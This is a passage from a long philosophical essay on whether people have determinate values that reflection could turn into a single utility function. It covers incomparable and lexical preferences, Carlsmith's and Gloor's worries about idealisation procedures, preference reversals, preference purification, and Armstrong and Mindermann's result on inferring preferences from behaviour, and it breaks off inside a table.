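Robert Aumann began this work in 1962 by dropping completeness from von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. He showed that, under suitable conditions, some single function still gives a higher expected value to whichever gamble the person strictly prefers. The average of u₁ and u₂ does this for Leila. But it assigns both clarinet and law a value of 4, just as it would if she were indifferent, so nobody could tell from it that she leaves them unranked. Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok showed in 2004 that if a person's preferences satisfy transitivity, independence and a suitable form of continuity, some set U of functions represents them exactly, including which options are unranked.

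A set of functions is less useful than a single one when Leila has to choose. Suppose she could also work in a law firm for musicians, which scores 4 on u₁ and 3 on u₂. Neither clarinet nor law beats it on both functions, but a coin toss between them does, with expected values of 4.5 and 3.5. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) describes a theory by the philosopher Isaac Levi that handles such cases by considering every weighted average of a person's values. The musicians' firm is not the best option on any average of u₁ and u₂, so Levi's rule excludes it. Clarinet and law both remain, and the rule gives her no reason to pick one over the other. Critics also argue that people with incomplete preferences are vulnerable to money pumps, so there is a further question about how Leila should choose over time.

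### Values that always come first

Preferences that rank every option can also lack a utility function. Suppose a father always ranks options by his daughter's health and considers his own comfort only to break ties, where both vary continuously from 0 to 1. His ordering is complete and transitive. Philosophers call it lexical because dictionaries order words the same way, by the first letter and then by the second.

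Gérard Debreu showed in the 1950s that no real-valued function represents such an ordering. Suppose some function u did. At every level of health h, the father prefers full comfort to none, so u(h, 1) is greater than u(h, 0), and we can choose a rational number between them. At any higher level of health h′, he prefers even the option without comfort to every option at h, so the interval from u(h′, 0) to u(h′, 1) lies wholly above the interval from u(h, 0) to u(h, 1). The rational numbers chosen for different levels of health must therefore be different. But there are as many levels of health as there are real numbers from 0 to 1, which is more than there are rational numbers, so u cannot exist.

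A vector of utilities can represent the father's preferences, although a single number cannot. Each option has a pair of utilities (h, c), and the second entry matters only when the first entries are equal. For gambles, we take the expected value of each entry. The father's preferences then satisfy every axiom except continuity. He prefers (1, 0) to (0, 1), and (0, 1) to (0, 0). A gamble with chance p of (1, 0) and otherwise (0, 0) has expected value (p, 0). He prefers this gamble to (0, 1) if p is above zero, however small, and prefers (0, 1) if p is zero, so no p makes him indifferent between them.

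Someone can say that no amount of comfort could outweigh a child's health without having lexical preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some amount of one good may be better than any amount of another even though both have precise cardinal values. If health is worth 2, and n units of comfort are worth n/(n + 1), then comfort never reaches 1 and never outweighs health. A father with these values would still give up a tiny chance of his child's health for comfort he was sure to get, which a father with lexical preferences would refuse. People take tiny risks like this all the time, such as when they cross the street for a ten-dollar bill, so I doubt that many would keep lexical preferences once they noticed.

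### The case for comparability

Dorr and colleagues argue that Leila's supposed gap conflicts with the logic of words like "better". They defend Comparability, the principle that if x and y are each at least as F as themselves, then x is at least as F as y or y is at least as F as x. The self-comparison condition excludes nonsensical comparisons, such as whether the square root of two is as tall as the Eiffel Tower.

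They begin with inferences that sound valid, such as "Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's, so Kyle's paper is better than Taylor's". If the two papers were incomparable, the premise would be true and the conclusion false. An opponent might reply that anyone who compares two papers assumes they are comparable. But suppose that Taylor's paper is better written and Kyle's is more accurate, and a teacher says, "Even if Taylor's paper is as good as Kyle's, she will only get an A−." Nobody would object that the teacher had wrongly assumed the papers were comparable.

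Their more powerful argument uses a principle they call Strong Monotonicity, which implies that a good career is better than one that isn't good. At some salary, an extra ten dollars turns a clarinet career that isn't good into one that is. If the small-improvement argument works generally, some law career is incomparable with both clarinet careers. But that law career must be better than the poorer clarinet career if it is good, and worse than the richer one if it isn't, so it is comparable with one of them.

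A defender of gaps could say that no law careers are incomparable at that boundary. But the same argument applies to "very good", "extremely good" and "one of the best", so the defender would need an exception at every such boundary. *In defense of value incomparability* (Risberg and Carlson, 2024) defends incomparability against this family of arguments.

One reply, suggested by the set of utility functions, is to reject Strong Monotonicity. Suppose a career counts as good if it scores at least 2.001 on both u₁ and u₂. Then law is good and the original clarinet career is not, but law isn't better than the clarinet, because the clarinet scores higher on u₁. The example is consistent, so the principle isn't a logical truth on every reading of "good". But "a good career is better than one that isn't good" sounds obviously true, and anyone who rejects the principle has to explain why it sometimes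 isn't. Someone who prefers the vagueness explanation can keep the principle by giving each function its own standard for "good".

Dorr and colleagues also think that the small-improvement argument proves too much. The head of a hiring committee might say that two candidates have equally good CVs, so the committee should read their writing samples. It would be silly to object that one more term of teaching would have made one CV better. Dorr and colleagues suggest that people often use "equally good" loosely, and draw finer distinctions only when someone mentions a small improvement. That may explain some everyday cases, but it is less convincing about Leila, who can keep the ten dollars in mind and still not prefer the clarinet.

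Even if Comparability is true, Leila's reflected preferences may be incomplete. The principle covers attitudes as well as value, since people also say that they like or admire one thing more than another. But Dorr and colleagues allow that some technical relations are exceptions. Logicians, for instance, call one claim "at least as strong as" another when the first entails the second, and in many pairs neither claim entails the other. A decision theorist can likewise define A ≽ B to mean that Leila would judge A at least as good as B after full reflection. One of the careers may be at least as good as the other even if she would make neither judgment.

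### A coin toss between two lives

Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *Share the Sugar*, argue against incomparability without relying on how people talk. Their example has an artist and a banker, replaced here by the clarinettist and the lawyer. Suppose Leila must choose between two lotteries that determine the careers of two students, Ines and Omar, on one toss of a fair coin.

| | Heads | Tails |
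|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | Ines: clarinet; Omar: law | Ines: law; Omar: clarinet |
| Lottery 2 | Both: clarinet with $10 more | Both: law |

Each student has an even chance of either career in both lotteries, but the clarinet career pays better in Lottery 2, so Lottery 2 gives each student better prospects. A principle the paper calls Personal Good then implies that Lottery 2 is better overall. This principle applies only where each person has the same probability of existing in both lotteries, so it doesn't depend on any view about the value of existence.

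Lottery 1 always produces one clarinettist and one lawyer, while Lottery 2 produces either two clarinettists or two lawyers. If the careers are incomparable, one of each seems incomparable with two of either, and ten dollars apiece won't change that. So no possible result of Lottery 2 is better than any possible result of Lottery 1. A principle the paper calls Negative Dominance then implies that Lottery 2 is not better than Lottery 1. The two principles contradict each other here, so anyone who accepts both must give up incomparability.

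Tarsney and colleagues think the most natural reply is to reject Negative Dominance, and Leila's two functions illustrate how it could fail. Summed over the students, Lottery 1 scores 9 on u₁ and 7 on u₂ however the coin lands. Lottery 2 scores 12.002 on u₁ and 4.002 on u₂ if the coin lands heads, and 6 and 10 if it lands tails, so neither result beats Lottery 1 on both functions. But Lottery 2's expected values, 9.001 and 7.001, are higher on both, because of the heads result on u₁ and the tails result on u₂. Leila can therefore prefer Lottery 2 without settling which function is right.

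Some defenders of gaps can't give this reply, because they accept a stronger principle than Negative Dominance, one that compares the prizes separately for each way the coin might land. Suppose the coin decides which of two doors hides the clarinet career and which hides the law career, and the second door always has an extra ten dollars behind it. However the coin lands, the second door's prize is not better than the first's, so on the stronger principle Leila has no reason to favour the second door. This conflicts with stochastic dominance, the widely accepted principle that a lottery is better if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value and a higher chance of reaching some. Negative Dominance avoids this conflict, because the second door might hide the clarinet career with the extra ten dollars, which is better than the plain clarinet career that might be behind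 the first. Anyone who accepts the stronger principle must also accept Negative Dominance, so they have to reject Personal Good instead.

The reply also has an odd result for theories that defer to a person's better-informed self. Leila prefers Lottery 2 before the toss. If she knew how the coin would land, whether heads or tails, she would have no preference between the lotteries. The extra information would correct no mistake, yet it would remove a preference that looks reasonable.

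Because the argument concerns outcomes for several people, it applies to Leila's reflected values only if she cares about what is best overall and accepts both principles. It is, however, a problem for philosophers who use incomparability to avoid paradoxes about population size.

### Finding a better option

London and Mohseni ask whether a closer look at her options might spare Leila from having to weigh her values. They model reflection as dividing a roughly described act into more specific ones. For example, "become a clarinettist" might divide into teaching at a conservatoire and touring as a freelance.

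Their first theorem concerns someone who has a single utility function. It assumes that she values the act now as much as she expects to value it after looking closer, and that she thinks the more specific acts might differ in value. Suppose the clarinet career is her best option, worth 6, and she expects one version to be worth 8 and the other 4, but doesn't yet know which is which. If she chooses without looking, she is equally likely to end up in either version and gets 6 on average, whereas looking first lets her choose the one worth 8. Looking closer therefore has positive expected value, and she should continue as long as the expected gain outweighs the time and effort.

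The theorem about dilemmas applies the same idea to two values at once. Let u₁ and u₂ now stand for separate values, and suppose Leila is equally likely to end up in either version of the clarinet career. The conservatoire post scores 8 on u₁ and 5.5 on u₂, and freelance touring scores 4 and −1.5, so the clarinet career still averages 6 and 2. Law scores 3 and 5. The conservatoire post beats law on both values, and Leila can take it without deciding how to weigh freedom against security. The step from "better on every value" to "better overall" relies on a principle called Strong Pareto, which Hedden and Muñoz, in *Dimensions of Value*, defend against recent counterexamples.

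The theorem assumes that the possibilities Leila takes seriously include a whole region in which some more specific act wins on both values. It concludes only that she has a positive probability of finding such an act, which follows almost directly from the assumption. London and Mohseni call the assumption mild because it fails only if she is certain that no such act exists. But the probability could be tiny, and they accept that a closer look may give her more options without resolving the dilemma. The model also covers only reflection that makes her existing commitments more precise, not reflection that transforms what she cares about.

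Two further theorems extend the idea to conflicts between people. An arborist and a baker want the same rare orange, and at first each sees any gain for the other as a loss. Then they discover that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind. London and Mohseni prove that if two bargainers may turn out to weigh the parts of a good differently, both can expect to gain from examining it more closely. In the extreme case where each cares only about the part the other doesn't want, both payoffs double. They prove a similar result for simple games in which one player's gain is initially the other's loss. That proof assumes that the newly discovered differences don't tend to help one player while harming the other, so it doesn't apply to chess or poker.

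None of these theorems fills the original gap in Leila's preferences. The small-improvement argument concerns careers she has already imagined in full detail, so there may be nothing left to divide. Even if she finds the conservatoire post, she still has no preference between law and freelance touring, which scores higher on freedom and lower on security, although she no longer needs one to choose.

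## The view that reflection has many possible end points

Even if full reflection gave Leila a complete ranking of careers, the ranking might depend on how she reflected. Suppose that reading a musician's memoir early would lead her to rank the clarinet first, whatever she read afterwards, but reading it late would lead her to rank law first. Either ranking could be coherent, and a utility function could represent either, but "what Leila would value on full reflection" would then describe two different sets of values.

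Philosophers came to this problem by criticising full-information theories, which say that a person's good is what she would want if she knew all the relevant facts. Some doubted that anyone could have the full information these theories require, and others doubted that having it would settle what a person wants.

### What it takes to be fully informed

In Richard Brandt's version of the theory, a person reflects through a process he called cognitive psychotherapy. She repeatedly and vividly represents to herself every fact that would affect her desires, drawing on the science of her day, publicly accessible evidence and logic. Brandt described this as "value-free reflection". Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, objected that people can represent the same facts in many ways, and that the way they do so can change what they want.

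Suppose a woman is deciding whether to give up meat. She could study a table of figures about a slaughterhouse or watch a film shot inside it. Both could be accurate, yet the film might put her off meat when the table would not. Brandt could ask her to use both, but someone would still have to decide how many times she watches the film for each time she reads the table. If that choice affects the result, the process is no longer free of values.

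*Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (Sobel 1994) argues that the approach is unworkable. An ideal advisor who compares a person's possible lives has to know what each would be like, and some things can be learned only by experience, so she may have to live the lives herself. If she lives them one after another and remembers them all, the earlier lives affect how she experiences the later ones. After a life at an emperor's court, for example, she can't find out what it is like to be content in a village she has never left. If she forgets each life before starting the next, she experiences each as it really is, but ends up with many separate verdicts and no obvious way to combine them. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel as saying that the limitations idealisation removes "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value".

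In *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, Rosati (1995) criticised the same ideal, which she called a "birds-eye point of view" on all of one's possible lives. How a life feels depends partly on the character of the person living it. A sociable person and a recluse would experience a year in a lighthouse very differently, and nobody can be both at once. According to a review by Norlin (1995), Rosati also argued that a person's good must connect with what she cares about, so an advisor who has become very different from her may have no authority over her.

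Rosati questioned the authority of full-information theories partly because they identify a person with her current motivations, although her ideals may conflict with them. Beaulieu replies in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* that her ideals are among her motivations. The theory can then take her ideals into account, but she still needs a way to decide between an ideal and a conflicting desire.

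Defenders of full information can also say that rough comparisons are good enough. People can know that a day with a good novel is better than a day with toothache without living two whole lives. This is a fair reply if the aim is to give sensible advice, but it is less useful for finding a utility function, which also has to rank close cases, where the order in which someone has the experiences is most likely to matter.

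### Why a subjectivist should idealise

Subjectivists about well-being think things are good for a person because she has the right kind of desire for them. In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch asked why subjectivists should prefer her informed desires to her actual ones. He compared desires to a watch. Checking a watch's battery makes sense because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading *made* it three o'clock, a flat battery would not be a defect. Similarly, if desires make things good, it is unclear what would be wrong with uninformed ones.

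Subjectivists could say that informed desires give more plausible answers than uninformed ones. For example, a woman may desperately want to marry her high-school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible and the marriage would fail. Enoch replied that many theories could be made to fit our judgments about such cases, so a good theory needs further support. Subjectivists could also point out that people trust their desires more when they are well informed. Enoch thought this was because people assume, perhaps wrongly, that information helps them detect values that already exist. He conceded that his objection is weaker against subjectivists who openly propose to revise the ordinary idea of value, as many prominent ones do.

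Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, defends subjectivism against Enoch with the simpler answer that information shows a person what an option would really be like. To test which ice cream a person likes best, a careful tester might clear her palate between flavours, make sure she is equally hungry each time, and vary the order. The tester needs no view about which flavour ought to win. Enoch defended his position in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

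Sobel's answer gives subjectivists a good reason to correct ignorance about the options, but not obviously a reason to make a person calmer or more sympathetic, or to resolve conflicts between things she wants when she already knows what they are like. The ice-cream test also depends on clearing the palate, and Sobel's earlier paper suggests that an advisor comparing whole lives may have no way to do the equivalent.

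### Carlsmith's problem

In a 2021 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers the view that something is valuable for a person because she would value it after some idealisation procedure, which had been roughly his best guess about the nature of value. He begins with Clippy, an imaginary robot whose programmers wrote "maximise paperclips" into the part of its software that holds its utility function. They could make Clippy cleverer and better informed while checking that the function stayed the same. But they wouldn't need to idealise Clippy to learn what it values, because they could read the function.

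Carlsmith assumes that people have no such component. Their beliefs, desires and habits of thought are mixed together, and idealisation is meant to turn the mixture into a definite set of values. On this view, a person's real values are whatever the right procedure produces, so nobody can test a procedure by checking whether it preserved them. Yet some procedures, such as brainwashing, clearly don't count, and Carlsmith wants to know what distinguishes them from the ones that do.

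One of his examples is a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or direct logical errors. An altruist who learns that it would convert him too might call it brainwashing, but after reading it he would think it had shown him a better way to live. It is unclear whether the altruist's idealised self should have read it. One test would exclude any influence that could have persuaded him regardless of its content, as a gifted orator might. But the novel may persuade him because of its content, in which case the test would not exclude it. The test would also count against a woman's love for her home town, because she would have loved a different town if she had grown up there.

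In another example, Carlsmith imagines a successor to himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, since no human brain could hold all the relevant facts. The successor's ideal world is full of light bouncing between tiny mirrored machines. He can't explain its appeal, except to say that it is a bit like happiness and a bit like abstract jazz, and he thinks it probably isn't conscious. Carlsmith can create either this world or a field of happy puppies. He is drawn to the puppies, but the successor warns him that choosing them would be a terrible mistake. The successor may have seen something that matters enormously by Carlsmith's own standards, or he may have changed so much that his values are now alien to Carlsmith's.

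To settle such cases, someone has to specify which procedure counts. Carlsmith considers whether that choice should depend on the person's actual attitudes, her idealised attitudes, or neither.

### Fixing the procedure in advance

The most natural procedure to choose in advance is to give everyone full information. Carlsmith describes a man who wants his puppy to be happy but doesn't know that it is a simple robot that feels nothing. If he knew, he would stop caring about it. Information helps here because he is trying to make a conscious animal happy and is failing.

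In most of the cases that attract people to idealisation, the person already knows the relevant facts. A man might know that giving $10,000 to a malaria charity would probably save several lives, but still be inclined to spend it on a grand piano. If he imagined those lives more vividly, he would give the money away. Anyone who says that he should go by his vivid imagination has assumed that it is a better guide than his ordinary state of mind. Requiring him to be calm, sympathetic or unbiased raises the same problem, since each requirement favours some values over others.

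If the procedure only supplies information, it may leave too much undecided. Carlsmith appeals to David Hume's view that facts alone can't determine what someone should want for its own sake. If so, someone who knew every fact would still have to weigh her loyalty to her family against her concern for strangers, and the weight she settles on may depend on the order in which she learned things. In ordinary life, a person might fall in love with someone who admires the Stoics, move to another state with her, and come to share her friends' opinions. Even if that person eventually learned everything, some effects of what they learned first might remain.

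Reflective equilibrium has similar gaps, since someone has to decide how much weight simple principles should get against judgments about particular cases. One suggestion is to copy the balance that works in science, where people can check their results. But if simplicity helps in physics because the truth there is often simple, that is no reason to favour it where there is no independent truth to find. Another suggestion is to let many copies of the person argue, trade and vote, but the result could depend on which voting rules they used.

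### Letting the person decide

Perhaps each person's own attitudes should determine how to idealise her. If Anna trusts her judgments about cases more than she trusts simple principles, the procedure for idealising her should also give those judgments more weight. Yudkowsky's proposal takes this approach by appealing to what someone would want if he were more the person he wishes he were.

Anna may be as conflicted about procedures as she is about everything else. Carlsmith compares asking her to choose one to telling a group that disagrees about voting systems to choose one by voting under the best system. The method she would choose for working out her values might vary with the weather, her breakfast or the books she had read, and the answer to which of those choices best represented her might vary too. So her way of thinking may not contain the definite method that a defender might hope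 to find there and simply carry out.

Letting Anna choose also gives her opinions about procedures special authority over the rest of what she cares about. Carlsmith gives the example of a woman who wants her co-worker to suffer but wishes she didn't. Most people hope the wish will prevail. But both are desires, and the fact that one is about the other doesn't explain why it should prevail. Carlsmith has a similar doubt about letting coherence override a person's other values.

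Finally, Anna could no longer be mistaken about which procedure to use. Yet if she learned that her preferred method of reflection would make her give up something she cherishes, she might reasonably take that as a reason to doubt the method. Other people might choose to lock in their present beliefs and never find out that some are false. Anyone who objects that they wouldn't choose this if they were better informed is appealing to their idealised attitudes.

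### Letting the idealised person decide

Using idealised attitudes to choose the idealisation procedure is circular. The right procedure is supposed to be the one Anna would choose if she were idealised, but nobody can say what "idealised" means here without already having a procedure.

One could accept the circle and require only that Anna would endorse the procedure once she had the values it gave her, but conflicting procedures can pass this test. If the altruist reads the novel, he becomes an egoist who is glad he read it, and if he avoids it, he remains an altruist who is glad he avoided it, so both procedures pass. Brainwashing could also pass if it made its victims grateful for it.

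Carlsmith also considers adding checks. Ten copies of Anna might think for a thousand years, taking no step of reasoning that another ten copies would reject after a thousand years of thought. But the process could instead use a hundred copies or a billion years, and the checkers could have checkers of their own. If Anna only wanted good advice, she could stop when more checking was no longer worth the trouble. A stopping point is harder to justify when the result is supposed to determine her values, because a longer process might have found a mistake.

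### Under-defined values

Choosing a procedure for reflection might not determine the result. Gloor (2022), in *The "Moral Uncertainty" Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, distinguishes the environment in which a person reflects from the strategy she follows there. His favourite environment is a comfortable place to think, such as a mansion by a lake, with an AI adviser that can run simulations. The person could use these simulations to find out what a copy of herself would value if it had read the philosopher Derek Parfit before the blog LessWrong instead of after it. At the end, she must give the adviser a precise statement of her values, which need not be a utility function.

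She would have to make many decisions along the way, and each could affect the outcome:

- **Company.** Years alone might make her lonely and bored, but any companions would influence her, partly because she would sympathise with their values.
- **Urgency.** The outside world is on pause, so there is no poverty to relieve while she thinks. She may be less likely to build her life around urgent problems than she would have been at home.
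- **Order.** If her attachment to a principle grows each time she brings her views into equilibrium, the principles she meets first have an advantage.
- **Advice.** Even an adviser designed to be neutral has to choose how to word things.

Gloor calls a person's values under-defined if no unique set of values can be identified as hers, even with full knowledge of her beliefs and psychology. This could happen because she learns everything and still can't decide, or because she confidently reaches different values when some small detail of her reflection changes, as Leila does with the memoir. Gloor gives reasons to expect such differences but doesn't measure how large they would be.

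He doesn't think under-defined values are always a problem. The open questions may have no bearing on what Anna does, or she may know about them and not mind. It is a problem if she would have reflected differently had she known about them. For instance, she might have avoided forming convictions because she expected the right answer to become obvious eventually.

Gloor compares doing good to athletic fitness. A marathon runner and a sprinter are both fit, and someone can train for marathons while knowing that another person could reasonably train for sprints. He thinks people who want definite values must eventually commit to some principles, but that the right time to do so varies from person to person. People who expect important discoveries have good reason to wait, while those who already have firm convictions risk losing something they care about if they hand the decision to a procedure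 they don't fully understand.

### How much agreement is enough

Carlsmith suggests several replies to his argument. One is that a wide range of procedures might lead to roughly the same values, at least given enough time and information. The order in which Anna read her books might then affect how long she took to reach her final values, but not what those values were.

Idealisation procedures that disagree on some questions might still agree on many others. Carlsmith doubts that many of his possible idealised selves would want to fill the universe with helium or eat as many bricks as they could. If none of his plausible idealised selves wants to torture cats, then torturing cats would be a mistake by his standards, even if they disagree about other things. He might also reasonably prefer the world any of them would create to the one he would create without further reflection.

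He also suggests that some indeterminacy may be tolerable, as it is with a vague word like "bald". The phrase "what Anna would value on reflection" might be clear enough to guide her in many cases but not in others.

These replies defend idealisation well, but each person has a single utility function only if reflection fully converges. If a person's preferences are coherent at every end point that acceptable procedures could lead to, each end point has its own utility function. An adviser could then call one option better for her than another only where all the functions agree, as with Leila's two functions for the careers.

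Suppose Karim has inherited some money, and that reflection could lead him to either of two end points.

| Option | u₁ | u₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Build a clinic | 8 | 5 |
| Protect a forest | 4 | 7 |
| Buy bricks and eat them | 0 | 0 |

Both functions rank the clinic and the forest above the bricks, so an adviser can safely tell Karim not to buy bricks. They disagree about whether the clinic or the forest is better, so the adviser can't recommend one over the other. This resembles Leila's preferential gap, but her two functions represented things she cared about at the same time, whereas Karim would have a complete ranking at either end point.

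Averaging the functions would give a single ranking, but the averages mean little until someone chooses a common scale. The clinic averages 6.5 and the forest 5.5. But the unit of utility is a convention, so we could equally multiply every number in u₂ by ten, which would raise the clinic's average to 29 and the forest's to 37. A majority vote avoids the problem of scale, but it can produce a cycle. If the rankings at three end points are A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, a majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

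A single eccentric end point can destroy unanimity. If one acceptable procedure led Karim to love eating bricks, the adviser could no longer rule that out. So partial agreement helps only if someone can exclude bad procedures, which was the problem Carlsmith started with. Excluding bad procedures is still easier than finding the single correct one, since people may agree that brainwashing is unacceptable while disagreeing about how much weight to give simplicity.

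### Choosing instead of discovering

Carlsmith concludes that people have to create some of their values by choosing them. For example, someone might believe that she should do whatever she would do with full information. Once she has full information, by her rule she should do whatever she would do in exactly her situation. But what she would do depends on the decision she is trying to make, so at some point she has to make up her mind without the rule's help.

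Carlsmith therefore treats idealised selves as advisers whom a person may trust to different degrees. A friend of his was distressed by the thought that his own idealised self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith thinks the friend could simply reject that self, even if every procedure led to it. He admits that he cannot fully explain how such a choice differs from picking at random, but he points out that people who face these choices are not indifferent, whereas someone choosing between two identical bales of hay is.

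This is mainly an objection to the authority of idealised values. If the friend may reject a self that every procedure leads to, his freedom to do so doesn't depend on reflection having several end points. People also have to make choices during reflection, but different choices may still lead to the same values, just as two people can sort a pack of cards by different methods and finish with the cards in the same order.

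Carlsmith allows that reflection might converge, and his examples show only how it could fail to. Smith's two philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, don't settle the matter either, because two people can disagree for ever even if each has only one possible end point. Showing that one person has several end points would require evidence that she would reach different values by different acceptable routes and would keep them after learning about the other routes. Simulations can show when a given model of reflection behaves this way, but not whether people do.

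## The view that people have no determinate values to idealise

Every idealisation procedure needs something to start from. The woman who wanted her father to take the pills in the blue bottle had a definite aim, so a helper only had to correct her belief about the label. Some psychologists, economists and AI researchers doubt that people's values are usually that definite. If they are right, reflection might still leave a person with consistent values, but nobody could say that she had held those values all along, or that they were a corrected version of values she had held before.

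Three separate arguments cast doubt on whether people have determinate values to idealise. Experiments suggest that people often form a preference only when asked for one. Some economists argue that removing the errors from a person's choices would not leave a set of rational preferences. A mathematical result shows that the same behaviour fits many combinations of values and errors.

### Preferences formed on demand

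Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, ran three experiments with 261 male undergraduates. The students chose one bet from each of many pairs and later priced each bet separately. In each pair, the "P bet" offered a higher probability of winning and the "dollar bet" offered more money. Some students named prices as sellers and others as buyers. Some played the bets for real, while others earned an hourly wage.

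When students chose the P bet, they often put a higher price on the dollar bet. To see why this is a problem, take a P bet with a 90% chance of $10 and a dollar bet with a 20% chance of $50. A student chooses the P bet, but says that it is worth $8 to him and that the dollar bet is worth $14. If he means what he says, then

P bet ≻ dollar bet ∼ $14 ≻ $8 ∼ P bet.

By transitivity, he prefers the P bet to itself.

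Slovic and Lichtenstein had designed the pairs to produce this result. In earlier work they had found that the prices people set depended mainly on the payoffs, while their choices depended mainly on the probabilities. Their explanation is that someone setting a price starts from the amount he could win and adjusts it downwards for the bet's other features, so that amount influences the price most. Someone choosing between two bets has no such natural starting point.

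In *Response-induced reversals of preference in gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same pattern among experienced gamblers playing for real money in a Las Vegas casino. This is evidence against the explanation that the students were careless because they had little experience of gambling. The reversals occurred both with bets that would lose money on average and with bets that would make money.

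Many psychologists conclude that people construct preferences when they need them, but a constructed preference can still be determinate. Someone who multiplies 17 by 24 also constructs the answer when asked, and any correct method gives 408. With the bets, however, choosing and pricing are both reasonable methods, and they give opposite answers. The student may still have a real preference that one of the methods measures badly. The explanation gives some reason to distrust the prices, because people seem to start from the wrong place when they set them. But choices are also biased, towards the probabilities, so they are not obviously the better measure.

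Lichtenstein and Slovic themselves draw a narrower conclusion. They write that "one need not call this behavior irrational", but that it casts doubt on expected utility as a description of how people decide. They also designed the bets in their experiments to be hard to compare. A mother's wish for her child to recover from an illness is unlikely to disappear when someone asks her about it differently. So the experiments are good evidence that some preferences don't exist until someone asks for them, but much weaker evidence that people have no settled values at all.

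### Removing the errors

Reflection might settle such cases by removing whatever distorts people's answers. Many behavioural economists take this approach to measure well-being when people choose inconsistently. They try to work out what a person would have preferred if she had reasoned properly. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that this makes sense only on an implausible picture of the mind.

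In a 1990 experiment, Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler asked students to value coffee mugs. Some students chose between a mug and various amounts of money. Others received a mug and then said whether they would sell it for those amounts. Both groups could go home with a mug or with the money, yet the median valuation was $3.12 among the choosers and $7.12 among the sellers. Being told that you own a mug seems a poor reason to value it more than twice as much. But we can't tell from this whether the sellers valued it too highly or the choosers too little.

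Preference purification is supposed to answer questions like this. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who want governments and firms to steer people towards better choices, appeal to what people would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Other economists have proposed a way to calculate the answer. They imagine a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient using the patient's inconsistent answers to an earlier survey about health risks. The doctor fits prospect theory to those answers to estimate how far the patient distorts probabilities and how much extra weight he gives to losses. She then replaces both estimates with the numbers that expected utility theory requires, and picks the treatment with the highest expected utility.

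According to Infante and colleagues, this approach treats a person as a rational agent inside a psychological shell. The inner agent has coherent preferences, which the shell distorts before they become choices. But psychologists have to explain rational choices as well as irrational ones, and no theory explains how the inner agent arrives at its preferences. Some economists identify the inner agent with slow, deliberate thinking, which psychologists contrast with fast, automatic thinking. Infante and colleagues reply that slow thinking evolved later and may depend on fast thinking, so there is little reason to expect it to produce a full set of coherent preferences by itself.

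Its best argument is a thought experiment about Joe, who picks whichever of cake and fruit his cafeteria displays more prominently. SuperReasoner is exactly like Joe, except that he has Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory, Gandhi's self-control and all the information ever published. So he knows precisely how much the fruit would improve his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. If some rule turned those facts into a single correct choice, he could apply it. But the paper finds no argument in economics or decision theory that such a rule exists.

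If there is no such rule, SuperReasoner has no preference between the cake and the fruit. He still feels Joe's pull towards whichever is more prominent. If he follows it, his choices depend on the display, but he breaks no principle of reasoning. If rationality required a complete ranking, he would have to invent a preference rather than discover one hidden in Joe.

This argument adds to the case for preferential gaps by showing that an irrelevant detail can decide a choice that falls in one. Leila's gap between the clarinet and the law leaves her choice open, whereas Joe's choice depends on how the food is displayed. An economist who watched him in one cafeteria could easily mistake the effect of the display for a taste for cake. But the argument assumes that nothing settles the choice between cake and fruit, so it shows only that correcting errors *need not* produce a ranking. Infante and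 colleagues also accept that some choices can be corrected. For example, they agree that customers make a mistake when they pay more than they need to for the same energy product, as often happens when companies sell it under complicated tariffs.

### Correcting preferences without an inner agent

The philosopher Daniel Hausman, who defends preference purification, replied that it doesn't need an inner agent. He describes a woman who cares about her health, knows that sugar binges harm it, and regrets each binge immediately afterwards. From her other attitudes alone, he argues, we can infer that she would choose fruit over cake if she were rational, whatever processes go on in her head. In *'On the Econ within'*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) accept that Hausman does not fully endorse the approach they criticise, but argue that his example still relies on an inner agent.

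*The Econ within or the Econ above* tries to make Hausman's reply more precise by distinguishing procedural rationality, which depends on how someone forms her attitudes, from structural rationality, which depends only on whether those attitudes fit together. It then defines a person's purified preferences as those she would have if her attitudes met all the requirements of structural rationality but otherwise stayed as close as possible to her actual ones. The woman intends to stay healthy, believes that this requires choosing the fruit, and believes that the choice is up to her. Her attitudes would fit together if she also intended to choose the fruit, and this can be true even if there is no rational agent inside her.

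This is a good reply to the complaint about psychology, but it makes the number of possible idealisations a more serious problem. An inner agent would have a single set of preferences, but a person's actual attitudes may have several equally close repairs, as the paper acknowledges. Maria can repair her circular preferences among the flats by reversing any one of the three, and each reversal puts a different flat first.

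The paper tries to ease such problems by treating purified preferences as evidence about a person's welfare, which also depends on things like health and friendship. Economists can use that reply if they have other ways of finding out what is good for Maria. The reply doesn't help a theory on which her idealised preferences *determine* what she values.

### Values and errors that fit the same behaviour

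Even if people do have definite values, a helper who watched them would still have to separate those values from the mistakes they make in pursuing them. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that the helper can't do this from behaviour alone, even knowing what a person would do in every situation.

They call that complete description of her behaviour her policy, π. A reward function R assigns a number to each action in each situation and represents what she wants. A planner p takes a reward function and returns a policy, so it represents how she tries to get what she wants, including all her biases. A pair (p, R) is compatible with her behaviour if p(R) = π.

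A woman takes an umbrella whenever it rains. She may want to stay dry and plan well. She may want to get wet and be perfectly bad at getting what she wants. Or she may want nothing at all and take the umbrella by reflex. The paper constructs three such pairs for any policy whatever:

| Planner | Reward function | Why the pair produces π |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | R_π, which gives 1 to whatever she would do and 0 to everything else | Her actual action always scores highest. |
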